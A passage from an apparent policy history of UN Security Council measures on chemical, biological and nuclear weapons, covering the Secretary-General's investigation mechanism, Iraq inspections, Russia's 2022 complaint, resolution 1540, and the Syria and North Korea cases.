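The method of investigating alleged attacks without facing a veto grew out of General Assembly action and the Iran–Iraq war. In 1982, after the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Asia, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reported breaches of the Geneva Protocol with the help of experts. In March 1984 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists to Iran without needing a Council vote, and they found that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used. Further missions followed, and in 1987 the Assembly asked for standing guidelines so that any member state could trigger an inquiry.

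The Council added its support in resolution 620, adopted unanimously on 26 August 1988, six days after the Iran-Iraq ceasefire. It encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly any member state's allegation that chemical, biological or toxin weapons had been used. It also decided to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons again. The five permanent members had agreed in advance that these inquiries could begin without their permission, though they could still veto any Council response.

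The mechanism is not subject to a veto, but it covers only alleged use, so a secret laboratory or stockpile falls outside it. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The investigators also need the consent of the state they visit, which North Korea and China would have refused in 1952. Secretaries-General have used the mechanism in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, each time over chemical weapons, but have not yet used it to investigate an alleged biological attack.

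### Iraq, the exception

On 3 April 1991, weeks after a coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687 under Chapter VII. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission, would inspect sites in Iraq, and Iraq could not sell oil freely until it had complied. That August the Council demanded that inspectors have immediate and unconditional access to any place or record they wished to see.

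Iraq was an unusual case because it had just lost a war, it was already under a trade embargo, and all five permanent members had voted for the inspections. It also could not object on grounds of sovereignty, since the inspections were part of the ceasefire terms.

Even with these powers, the inspectors needed more than four years to establish the truth about the biological programme. Iraq first said it had none and then, in August 1991, admitted only to defensive research. It presented its main production plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory. The breakthrough came when the inspectors learned from trade records that Iraq had imported nearly forty tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for a large part of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam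 Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, which it said it had destroyed in 1991. The inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Iraq admitted bulk production a month before Kamel defected, after inspectors pressed it over the figures on growth medium. His defection then led to the disclosure of the weapons themselves. Inspectors can therefore expose a hidden programme through patient accounting, provided that they can stay for years and the penalty for obstruction remains severe.

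The permanent members stopped agreeing before the inspections ended, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and none returned for nearly four years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no biological stockpile and concluded that Iraq had given up its programme in the mid-1990s, so the Council's inspections had worked better than the invading governments believed.

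### Russia's complaint of 2022

No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia, a permanent member, did so. Shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found proof of an American biological weapons programme there. At a Council meeting on 11 March, its delegate said the US Defense Department was financing and supervising at least 30 laboratories, where staff were making plague, anthrax, cholera and other pathogens more dangerous. The United States denied it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. China said the claims deserved international attention, and Gabon, Ghana and Kenya made the same point more cautiously.

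Since 2005 the Pentagon had openly helped Ukraine to secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks, through a programme that began with the clean-up of Soviet weapons sites. In 2022 it said it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites over two decades. The dispute was over the purpose of this work, which is difficult to prove but determines whether the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits it.

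In June 2022 Russia sent the two governments lists of questions under Article V, the Convention's clause on consultation, and asked for a formal meeting of the parties. The United States replied in August that Russia's notes consisted of assertions and mischaracterised documents. The meeting took place in Geneva from 5 to 9 September, with 89 states present. It was the second of its kind. The first, in 1997, considered Cuba's charge that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island. Both ended without a finding. In 2022 a small group of states backed Russia, a larger, mostly Western group called the charges fabricated, and a third, nearly as large as the second, avoided taking sides. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) attributes the inconclusive result to this lack of consensus on whether the allegations had merit.

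On 24 October Russia submitted its complaint to the Council with a draft resolution. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), the resolution would have led to the first Council investigation into alleged breaches of the Convention. A commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused, would have had about four weeks to investigate and report to the Council. It would then have presented its results to the Convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which UN Press (2022) dates to 28 November–16 December. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would work or take decisions. The Convention does not specify what kind of investigation the Council should run, as a UN official told Council members.

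On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The result differs from those of 1952, when the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | If permanent members voting no had abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1952 | Red Cross investigation | 10 | 1 | 0 | Passes, 10–0–1 |
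| 9 July 1952 | Presumption that the charges were false | 9 | 1 | 1 | Passes, 9–0–2 |
| 2 November 2022 | Commission on laboratories in Ukraine | 2 | 3 | 10 | Fails, 2–0–13 |

The Russian draft fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. According to the record of 9 July 1952, the second draft failed because a permanent member voted against it. In the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), by contrast, the president announced that the Russian draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes". A photo caption in the United Nations' *Security Council Meets on Threats to International Peace and Security* wrongly describes the three Western powers as having vetoed it.

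Russia argued that it had followed the treaty by putting its questions to the two governments, consulting the other parties and, when that settled nothing, going to the Council as Article VI allows. Its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said he was extremely disappointed that the Council had failed to activate the procedure. The Business Post's *UN rejects Russia call for biological weapons probe* quotes his complaint that Western countries had shown that "the law does not apply to them". The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said her government had voted no because the text rested on disinformation and bad faith.

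The ten abstentions matter more than either speech. Norway said it had studied the papers attached to the complaint and found mostly assertions and interpretations. It abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent and to protect honest complaints in future (Norway's Mission to the UN, *SC*, 2022). Mexico said Russia had not produced the credible evidence that Article VI requires, and Albania, Brazil, Ireland and Ghana also found the evidence insufficient. India gave a more procedural reason. It wanted such matters handled through consultation and the Convention's own provisions (India's Mission to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2022).

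Norway and Mexico's demand for strong evidence before an investigation could shut out honest complaints, because a state that suspects a hidden weapons programme may need an investigation to get that evidence. Without some threshold, however, any government could use the Council to give its propaganda the standing of an official inquiry, much as China and North Korea used Needham's commission. Russia had held parts of Ukraine and claimed to have captured documents, so its thin evidence counts against its allegations more than it would for a state with no access.

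Applying the duty of parties to a dispute to abstain would not have saved the draft either. That duty covers decisions under Chapter VI, which includes Article 34, the most natural basis for an investigation of this kind. If Russia and the United States had both abstained as parties, the count would have been one in favour and two against. The vote therefore provides little evidence about the negotiators' old fear. To test that fear, a complaint would need the support of at least nine members and then a veto from the permanent member it accused.

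Russia brought its allegations to the Review Conference that December, and the final document does not mention them.

### Where verification stands

Fewer disputes would need to reach the Council if the Convention had its own inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, notes that the treaty has no formal system to monitor compliance and relies instead on voluntary measures, such as information exchanges, and on complaints to the Council. The treaty's parties came closest to changing this in the 1990s. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in that effort as members of civil society, trace it to a special conference in September 1994 that agreed a mandate for negotiations. By 2001 the negotiators had a draft protocol with compulsory annual declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and an independent body to investigate suspected breaches.

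The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Iraq's record partly supports the first point, since inspectors with far greater powers took years to uncover its programme. But it also counts against that point, because the most important clue was a mismatch between imports and declared needs, the kind of discrepancy that compulsory declarations are meant to reveal.

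The 2022 Review Conference agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group's subjects included compliance and verification, and it was meant to finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it came close to creating two smaller bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation, but did not reach the required consensus. It missed the target date and was meeting again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports a video message that Secretary-General António Guterres sent to the delegates that day. He said that the Convention still had neither body and no way to verify compliance, while advances in AI and biotechnology were making the means of producing biological weapons easier to obtain.

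In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. The next Review Conference is due by the end of 2027. Decisions there also require consensus, so any party to the Convention can block a verification system, whereas only the five permanent members can veto a Security Council investigation.

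## Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, consists of promises between governments. The Security Council's members had also become worried about terrorists and private traffickers, whom those treaties reach only indirectly. On 28 April 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, which orders every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from them. It is the fullest example of Council legislation on dangerous technology, and Morocco has proposed a similar approach for AI.

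### Terrorist money and nuclear smuggling

The Council first laid down rules of this kind on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Until then its binding orders had nearly always concerned a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1373 instead ordered all states, with no end date, to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. The drafters took much of this from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so the resolution imposed these duties even on governments that had not joined the treaty. The Council did not define terrorism, which left each government to use its own definition. It also created a committee of all fifteen members and asked states to report to it within 90 days.

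The second reason for the resolution was the nuclear trade of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. For more than a decade Khan and a circle of businessmen in several countries sold uranium-enriching centrifuges, parts and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive law on exports of sensitive goods until 2010. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. That spring RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported Pakistan's assurance that it now controlled its nuclear assets, sites and material.

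The Non-Proliferation Treaty was poorly suited to stopping the Malaysian factory. It commits governments not to supply certain nuclear equipment without safeguards, but does not require them to punish a company that supplies it. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention does require its parties to make private violations a crime, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires them to take measures against such violations, but neither binds a state that has not joined.

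### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It names no country or incident. Chatham House, the London policy institute, noted in a briefing that this affirmation followed a 1992 declaration and gave the Council its ground for using Chapter VII. The verbs in the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs indicate how they differ in force.

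| Paragraph | Operative words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides | States give no support of any kind to non-state actors that seek these weapons or the means to deliver them |
| 2 | Decides | States adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, move or use them, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and financing |
| 3 | Decides | States account for and protect related materials, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit and re-export, with penalties |
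| 4 | Decides; calls upon | The Council sets up a committee for at most two years; states send it a first report within six months |
| 5 | Decides | No duty here alters rights and duties under the three weapons treaties, or the work of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates |
| 6 | Recognizes; calls upon | States draw up lists of goods to control, when necessary |
| 7 | Recognizes; invites | States that can help others to comply offer to do so |
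| 8 | Calls upon | States strengthen the treaties they have joined, carry them out in national law and inform industry and the public |
| 9 and 10 | Calls upon | States hold a dialogue on proliferation and cooperate against trafficking |
| 11 and 12 | Expresses its intention; decides | The Council monitors the results, may take further decisions and keeps the matter before it |

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition depends on whether a state authorised the particular act, so even a government official can be a non-state actor. Khan ran a government laboratory, but if he sold centrifuges without authorisation, as Pakistan maintained, he was a non-state actor in doing so. A private contractor that builds warheads on a government's orders is not a non-state actor. Governments'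 own weapons programmes therefore fall outside paragraphs 1 and 2.

Paragraph 3 requires controls against proliferation in general and does not mention non-state actors, so a state's export law ought to cover sales to foreign governments as well.

Resolution 1540 has a weak point in its definition of "related materials". The term covers goods and technology that someone could use to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but only if they fall under multilateral treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists. A government could in principle list an AI model for designing pathogens. But paragraph 6 only recommends that states draw up such lists, so they have a binding duty to control exports without a binding duty to specify which ones.

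The reporting duty is weaker than it looks for the same reason, since the Council "decides" to create the committee but only "calls upon" states to report to it.

### How the permanent members and the rest negotiated it

President George W. Bush asked for a resolution in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the Council voted on it, the American delegate, James Cunningham, said Bush's aims were to make proliferation a crime, give every country strong export controls, and secure sensitive materials. The United States had circulated a draft among the permanent members in December 2003. They debated it for months before the elected members or the public could join in, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

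The draft narrowed during those months. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how a counter-proliferation initiative became a more focused code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on. At China's request, the sponsors removed a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of suspect cargoes. The United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition for interdiction, in 2003. Cunningham praised the coalition straight after the vote and tied it to the milder paragraph 10, which only calls for cooperation consistent with international law.

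Six states outside the Council's sponsoring group (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for an open debate, which the Council held on 22 April. Thirty-five non-members asked to speak. UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004) put the total at about 50 speakers. The first, Lauro Baja of the Philippines, said his country made no weapons of mass destruction and had nothing to proliferate, yet would take on the same duties as the countries that did. "Those who are bound should be heard," he said, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

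States mostly agreed that the danger existed, but they disagreed over who should write the rules. Even Iran's delegate, in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, acknowledged that the Council meant to fill a gap before he raised questions about the method.

India and Pakistan both called the draft intrusive and denied that the Council could compel members to pass domestic laws, as Varadarajan (2004) reported in *India, Pak join forces against US move*. India also refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that the threat was not imminent and that existing treaties already prescribed suitable laws. He also said that the Council, where five nuclear powers held vetoes, was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation.

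Brazil had circulated an alternative paper on 8 April and amendments on 20 April, and complained that the sponsors had adopted few of its ideas. It wanted the Council to drop Chapter VII, since Article 25 of the Charter already makes Council decisions binding. It also wanted wording that respected the independence of national legislatures. Algeria accepted that the Council had to act because the matter was urgent and no binding standards existed. But it regarded this as an exception, and asked for a clause to end the committee's mandate and for treaty negotiations to run in parallel.

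The argument over Chapter VII mattered in practice because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier and based their legal case on earlier Chapter VII resolutions. Delegates could imagine similar action against a government that was late with its export law. Baja said he accepted as an article of faith the sponsors' assurance that the resolution would not in itself authorise enforcement.

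The sponsors revised the draft three times. Akram told the Council on 28 April what had won Pakistan's vote:

- At Pakistan's request, the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together at the start, so that nobody could read the rest as obligations.
- References to treaties now applied only to states that had joined them.
- The word "henceforth" in the preamble made clear that the rules did not reach back in time, which mattered to Pakistan less than three months after Khan's confession.
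- The committee would last no longer than two years.

Paragraph 2 now also let states choose their own legislation, "in accordance with their national procedures". Despite Brazil's objection, the Council adopted the whole resolution under Chapter VII.

All fifteen members voted in favour. The seven sponsors were France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Philippines had publicly expressed doubts only six days earlier. Akram voted yes for Pakistan but insisted that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and said Pakistan would refuse any demand to inspect its nuclear sites. India had no vote. The day before, India's Permanent Mission to the UN presented the draft, in its *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004), as a further step in a process that India had begun in the General Assembly.

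### Why no permanent member used its veto

Resolution 1540 required very little of the permanent members. They already had criminal laws and export controls covering most of what it demanded, while many smaller states had to start from almost nothing. Its definition of a non-state actor excluded their own arsenals from its scope. Algeria's delegate, Abdallah Baali, reminded the permanent members that in 2000 they had unequivocally promised to eliminate their nuclear weapons, but the binding paragraphs contain nothing on disarmament. By contrast, Baruch's plan of 1946 would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to open its territory. In 2004 each permanent member could vote for the resolution without giving up anything it valued, and could expect its own monopoly to be safer as a result.

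They also kept control over the committee's decisions because, like the Council's sanctions committees, it acts only when all fifteen members agree. France's delegate called this requirement the best guarantee of a dispassionate approach.

The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for the original American proposal, because the permanent members had spent months removing whatever any of them disliked before the vote. It is impossible to know whether China would have vetoed a text that included interdiction.

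### May the Council make law?

Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, gave the practice its name in his 2002 article *The Security Council Starts Legislating*. Writing about resolution 1373, he welcomed the new tool because treaty-making was too slow for some dangers, provided that the Council used it prudently. Stefan Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) identifies legislation by the duties it imposes, which are general and abstract, neutrally worded, applicable to an indefinite number of cases and usually without a time limit. The main duties in resolution 1540 easily meet these criteria, since only the resolution's committee had an expiry date.

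Talmon thought such resolutions lawful if they serve peace and security, go no further than the threat requires, and have broad support among the states they will bind.

Critics such as Matthew Happold, writing on resolution 1373, and Daniel Joyner, on resolution 1540, think the Council exceeded its powers. They read the Charter as giving the Council something like a police function, in which it decides under Article 39 whether a situation is a threat and takes measures until the threat has passed. They see this as different from setting standing rules against events that may never happen, which states normally do by treaty, with each free to refuse. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council created, said in the *Tadić* case of 1995 that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense.

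Critics can also point to Article 26, which lets the Council only propose arms regulations to governments and so suggests that the Charter's drafters wanted governments to have the final word.

Defenders of the resolution argue from the Charter's wording. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" without requiring the threat to have a location, and Article 41 lists measures the Council "may" order without stating that the list is complete. On Article 26, they can reply that resolution 1540 does not regulate any state's armaments. They can also cite the International Court of Justice, which held in 1962 that when the UN acts for one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to be acting within its powers.

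Brazil's 2004 position also helps them, perhaps more than Brazil intended, because a government that considers Article 25 sufficient accepts that the decision is binding.

Their argument from acceptance is weaker. Almost every state has since reported to the committee, and many have asked it for help, but several governments that supported the resolution called it exceptional and hoped a treaty would replace it. The General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, after years of negotiation that began before resolution 1540. The convention does not cover chemical or biological weapons, and the Council kept its own rules.

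The Council has legislated again, notably in resolution 2178 of 2014, which required all states to criminalise travel abroad to join terrorists, and in resolution 2396 of 2017, which required them to collect data on airline passengers. Both resolutions targeted terrorists and passed unanimously. The Council's practice from 2004 to 2017 therefore supports a power to set rules against private persons whom all the great powers fear, but gives much less support to a power to regulate governments' own conduct. No international court has had to rule on where the limit lies.

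### What states have done

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had submitted a first report and 157 had named an official as point of contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Governments describe their own laws in these reports, and the committee uses them to compile a matrix for each state that lists the measures the resolution requires and the state's corresponding laws. The committee has begun updating the matrices for a comprehensive review in 2027. A matrix can show that a law exists, but it contains little information about whether officials enforce it.

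Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had passed national export control legislation by 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The newsletter presents this as considerable progress, but five members still had no such legislation twenty-two years after paragraph 3 of the resolution made export controls compulsory. Much of the world's electronics trade passes through the region. Of the six states with laws, Singapore passed its law in 2002, two years before the resolution.

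The two most vocal objectors passed laws quickly, Pakistan an export control act in September 2004 and India a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The resolution may only have sped up Pakistan's law, since Akram had told the Council that Pakistan was already tightening its rules, and the Khan case gave it strong reason to. Malaysia, where the centrifuge factory had stood, took six years to pass its law.

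In *Complying by Denying* (2011), a statistical comparison of national export controls, Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth traced much of this variation to capacity, finding that states with the money and administration to run a licensing system were more likely to have one. If that is right, training and money will do more than threats. This kind of comparison explains which states have controls better than it explains how many would have had them without the resolution. American and European aid programmes also encouraged controls, as did many governments' wish to buy advanced technology from countries that ask for them.

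The slow pace in willing countries fits the explanation that states lack capacity. Costa Rica held its second workshop on a national plan in April 2026. Germany paid for the workshop, which had more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. The committee published its first technical guide to export controls only in the year before the March 2026 briefing. At that briefing, several Council members again complained that capacity was uneven and access to help was limited.

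Companies do some of the daily work. DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 how it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and EU sanctions lists. It would probably do much of this without resolution 1540, since breaking American sanctions is expensive. For a small state with few customs officers, this screening may still be the most effective check on what leaves the country.

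The rules have no effect where no government is in control. From 2015, Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in parts of Syria and Iraq where neither government could enforce its laws.

New technology is also difficult to control because designs and software can cross borders without a physical shipment to inspect. In resolution 2325 (2016), the Council called on states to take rapid scientific advances into account when they carry out resolution 1540. At a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, officials and companies discussed how far export controls can keep up with semiconductors, AI and biotechnology.

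### A committee that needs everyone's consent

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for failing to carry out resolution 1540. The committee does not publish a list of offenders, and a state that does nothing can expect an offer of help. This approach follows from the assurance that the sponsors gave in 2004. It makes sense for states that are too poor to comply, since punishment would not help them set up an export licensing office. But it also means that a government faces no penalty if it could comply and chooses not to because it benefits from smuggling.

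The committee's original mandate was for two years, but the Council extended it in 2006, 2008 and 2011. In November 2022, resolution 2663 extended the committee and its Group of Experts to 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*.

The committee's members disagree about how much freedom its experts should have. The expert group is supposed to have nine members but had six in March 2026. Its proposals go to the committee under a no-objection procedure, so one government's objection can stop a trip or a briefing. The United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists that they work under the committee's strict direction. In November 2025 Russia complained of attempts to widen the experts' role beyond their mandate. The United States said it was disappointed that the experts could not attend regional meetings because one Council member, which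 it did not name, was opposed.

The committee's routine paperwork can stall in the same way. In August 2025 its chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, reported that members were still working to approve a programme for the year ending in January 2026, according to UN Press' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. They agreed on the next programme in time. The UK government welcomed this in March 2026 in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, but warned that such consensus could not be taken for granted.

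The committee has also lacked a chair since January 2026, because Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a package and are divided over the committee on sanctions against Iran. France, the United Kingdom and the United States insist that the package include this committee, which they say the Council revived in 2025, while China and Russia deny that it exists. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a compromise Colombia proposed, to appoint the Iran chair separately. Most members accepted it, including the three Western powers, but China and Russia were uncomfortable because it required the Iran committee to meet.

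In the meantime, the Council's president, who changes every month, does the urgent work. The United States gave the 1540 Committee's annual briefing in March because it held the presidency that month. Some members apparently want the presidents to do only the minimum, because they fear that if the work runs smoothly, there will be no pressure to reach a deal.

The ten elected members and the five due to join in January 2027 jointly protested against the delay on 19 August, by which time it was the longest in the Council's history. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. No Council member opposes Resolution 1540, and all fifteen reaffirmed its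 importance in March. The comprehensive review is due by December 2027, and many members said it would depend on having a chair and a full group of experts.

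## Syria, North Korea and Iran

Resolution 1540 targets private traffickers, whom no permanent member wants to protect. Governments with weapons programmes are a harder case because many of them have the support of a permanent member. The Council still imposed binding measures on Syria, North Korea and Iran, and all five permanent members voted for the main texts. Russia, sometimes joined by China, later used its veto against the monitoring of all three.

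How much a veto could undo depended largely on how the Council had written each measure. A veto stops the Council from adopting a resolution, so the result is whatever happens when the Council does nothing. A permanent member can therefore keep sanctions that have no end date by vetoing their removal, and can end an inquiry that has a one-year mandate by vetoing its renewal.

Many of these renewals concern panels of experts, the independent investigators who report violations to a sanctions committee. They trace ships, search company registers, examine seized cargo and write to governments, which often do not reply. The Council set no end date for its sanctions on North Korea, but it renewed the mandate of the panel that monitored them for about a year at a time.

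### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. A UN team already in the city under the Secretary-General's mechanism confirmed the use of sarin, but its mandate did not include naming the attacker. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia, the government's main ally, proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September American and Russian ministers agreed on terms in Geneva. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

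The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted a schedule on 27 September 2013 for destroying the Syrian arsenal by the middle of 2014. That evening the Security Council made the schedule binding in resolution 2118. All fifteen members sponsored the draft and voted for it, according to the Council's record of the meeting. In *S/RES/2118 (2013)*, the Council decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of the schedule and must accept inspectors.

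Russia would not accept a resolution under Chapter VII because it feared the United States might later cite one as permission to attack. The Council therefore relied on the word "decides" and a reminder of states' duties under Article 25, much as Brazil had wanted it to do in resolution 1540. Members agreed to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). But those measures would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

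The disarmament went better than many officials had expected. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. A joint UN and OPCW mission oversaw their transport through a civil war to the port of Latakia, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea. After resolution 2118 passed, none of this needed another Security Council vote. The resolution's wording was only part of the reason for this progress, since Russia supported the disarmament and the Syrian government still feared American bombing. Syria had not declared everything, and it repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found gaps.

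### The inquiry that Russia ended

In the spring of 2014, reports emerged of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine on opposition towns. Chlorine is an industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully keep. OPCW investigators confirmed that it was being used as a weapon. Only the government's side had helicopters, but the investigators had no mandate to say who was responsible.

The Council filled this gap on 7 August 2015, when it unanimously adopted resolution 2235. The resolution created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW body, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The mandate lasted one year, and in November 2016 the Council renewed it for another. By then the investigators had attributed three chlorine attacks to government forces and one mustard gas attack to Islamic State. In February 2017 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed sanctions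 on people and companies linked to the government's attacks, the kind of penalty the Council had promised in 2013. Nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft.

Two months later sarin killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators planned to publish their findings on the attack by 26 October, and their mandate would expire on 17 November. On 24 October the United States asked the Council for a one-year renewal. Russia wanted to see the report first, but lost a procedural vote to postpone the decision. It then vetoed the renewal. UN Press recorded eleven votes in favour, Russia and Bolivia against, and China and Kazakhstan abstaining. Two days later the investigators reported that they were confident the Syrian government was responsible for the attack.

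Russia's request to read the report before voting was fairly reasonable, but it had read the report by 16 November, when it vetoed a second American draft. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* counted this as the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria. A rival Bolivian draft that Russia supported won only four votes. The next day, the last day of the mandate, Japan proposed a thirty-day extension to leave time for a compromise. Twelve members voted for it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria gas attacks probe*, but Russia vetoed it.

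Russia rejected the findings against its ally as illegitimate and demanded substantial reform of the inquiry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. One of its complaints had some basis, since the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. These demands could have opened a negotiation, but Russia had little reason to settle because the inquiry would end if the talks failed before its mandate expired. Western governments therefore had to offer concessions, which Russia could refuse. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017), a campaign group's statement from the day the mandate expired, gives the Western view that blocking the inquiry would make chemical attacks more acceptable.

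### A vote without a veto in The Hague

In April 2018 a chemical attack on the town of Douma killed dozens of people. Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new inquiry, and four days later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. Britain then took the matter to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting and have no veto. On 27 June, despite Russia's opposition, they voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

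Russia objected that the decision gave the OPCW a power that belonged to the Security Council. The objection is stronger against sanctions than against findings of fact, which do not require any state to act. The organisation set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. In April 2021, members of the Convention voted to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its right to vote. In January 2023, the team found that the air force had also carried out the Douma attack.

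The OPCW can do little more than that by itself. It cannot freeze assets or ban trade, and the Convention requires it to bring the gravest cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Russia could still veto any penalty in the Security Council. This left punishment to individual governments, through their own sanctions, and to a few national courts.

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the chemical programme, many more than Assad's government had declared. Resolution 2118 has no expiry date, so the duty to cooperate passed to the new authorities without another Council vote.

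### North Korea's sanctions and their monitors

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and in goods for nuclear and missile programmes. It also froze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes. Further tests led to more resolutions over the next eleven years, all unanimous. The last, resolution 2397 of 22 December 2017, limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and required states to send most North Korean workers home within two years. By then the Council had also banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, iron and textiles.

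The sanctions on North Korea stay in force until the Council changes them, and this has favoured the United States. China and Russia circulated drafts to ease them in 2019 and 2021, both of which the United States could have vetoed, but did not bring either to a vote.

China and Russia could veto any addition to the sanctions. In resolution 2397 the Council had said it would restrict oil supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, and on 26 May the Council voted on a United States proposal to reduce the limits on oil. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia cast the first vetoes of sanctions on North Korea. Two weeks later the General Assembly held its first debate under resolution 76/262, which requires one after a veto. Like the promise over Syria, the one in resolution 2397 failed because it left the penalty to a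 future vote.

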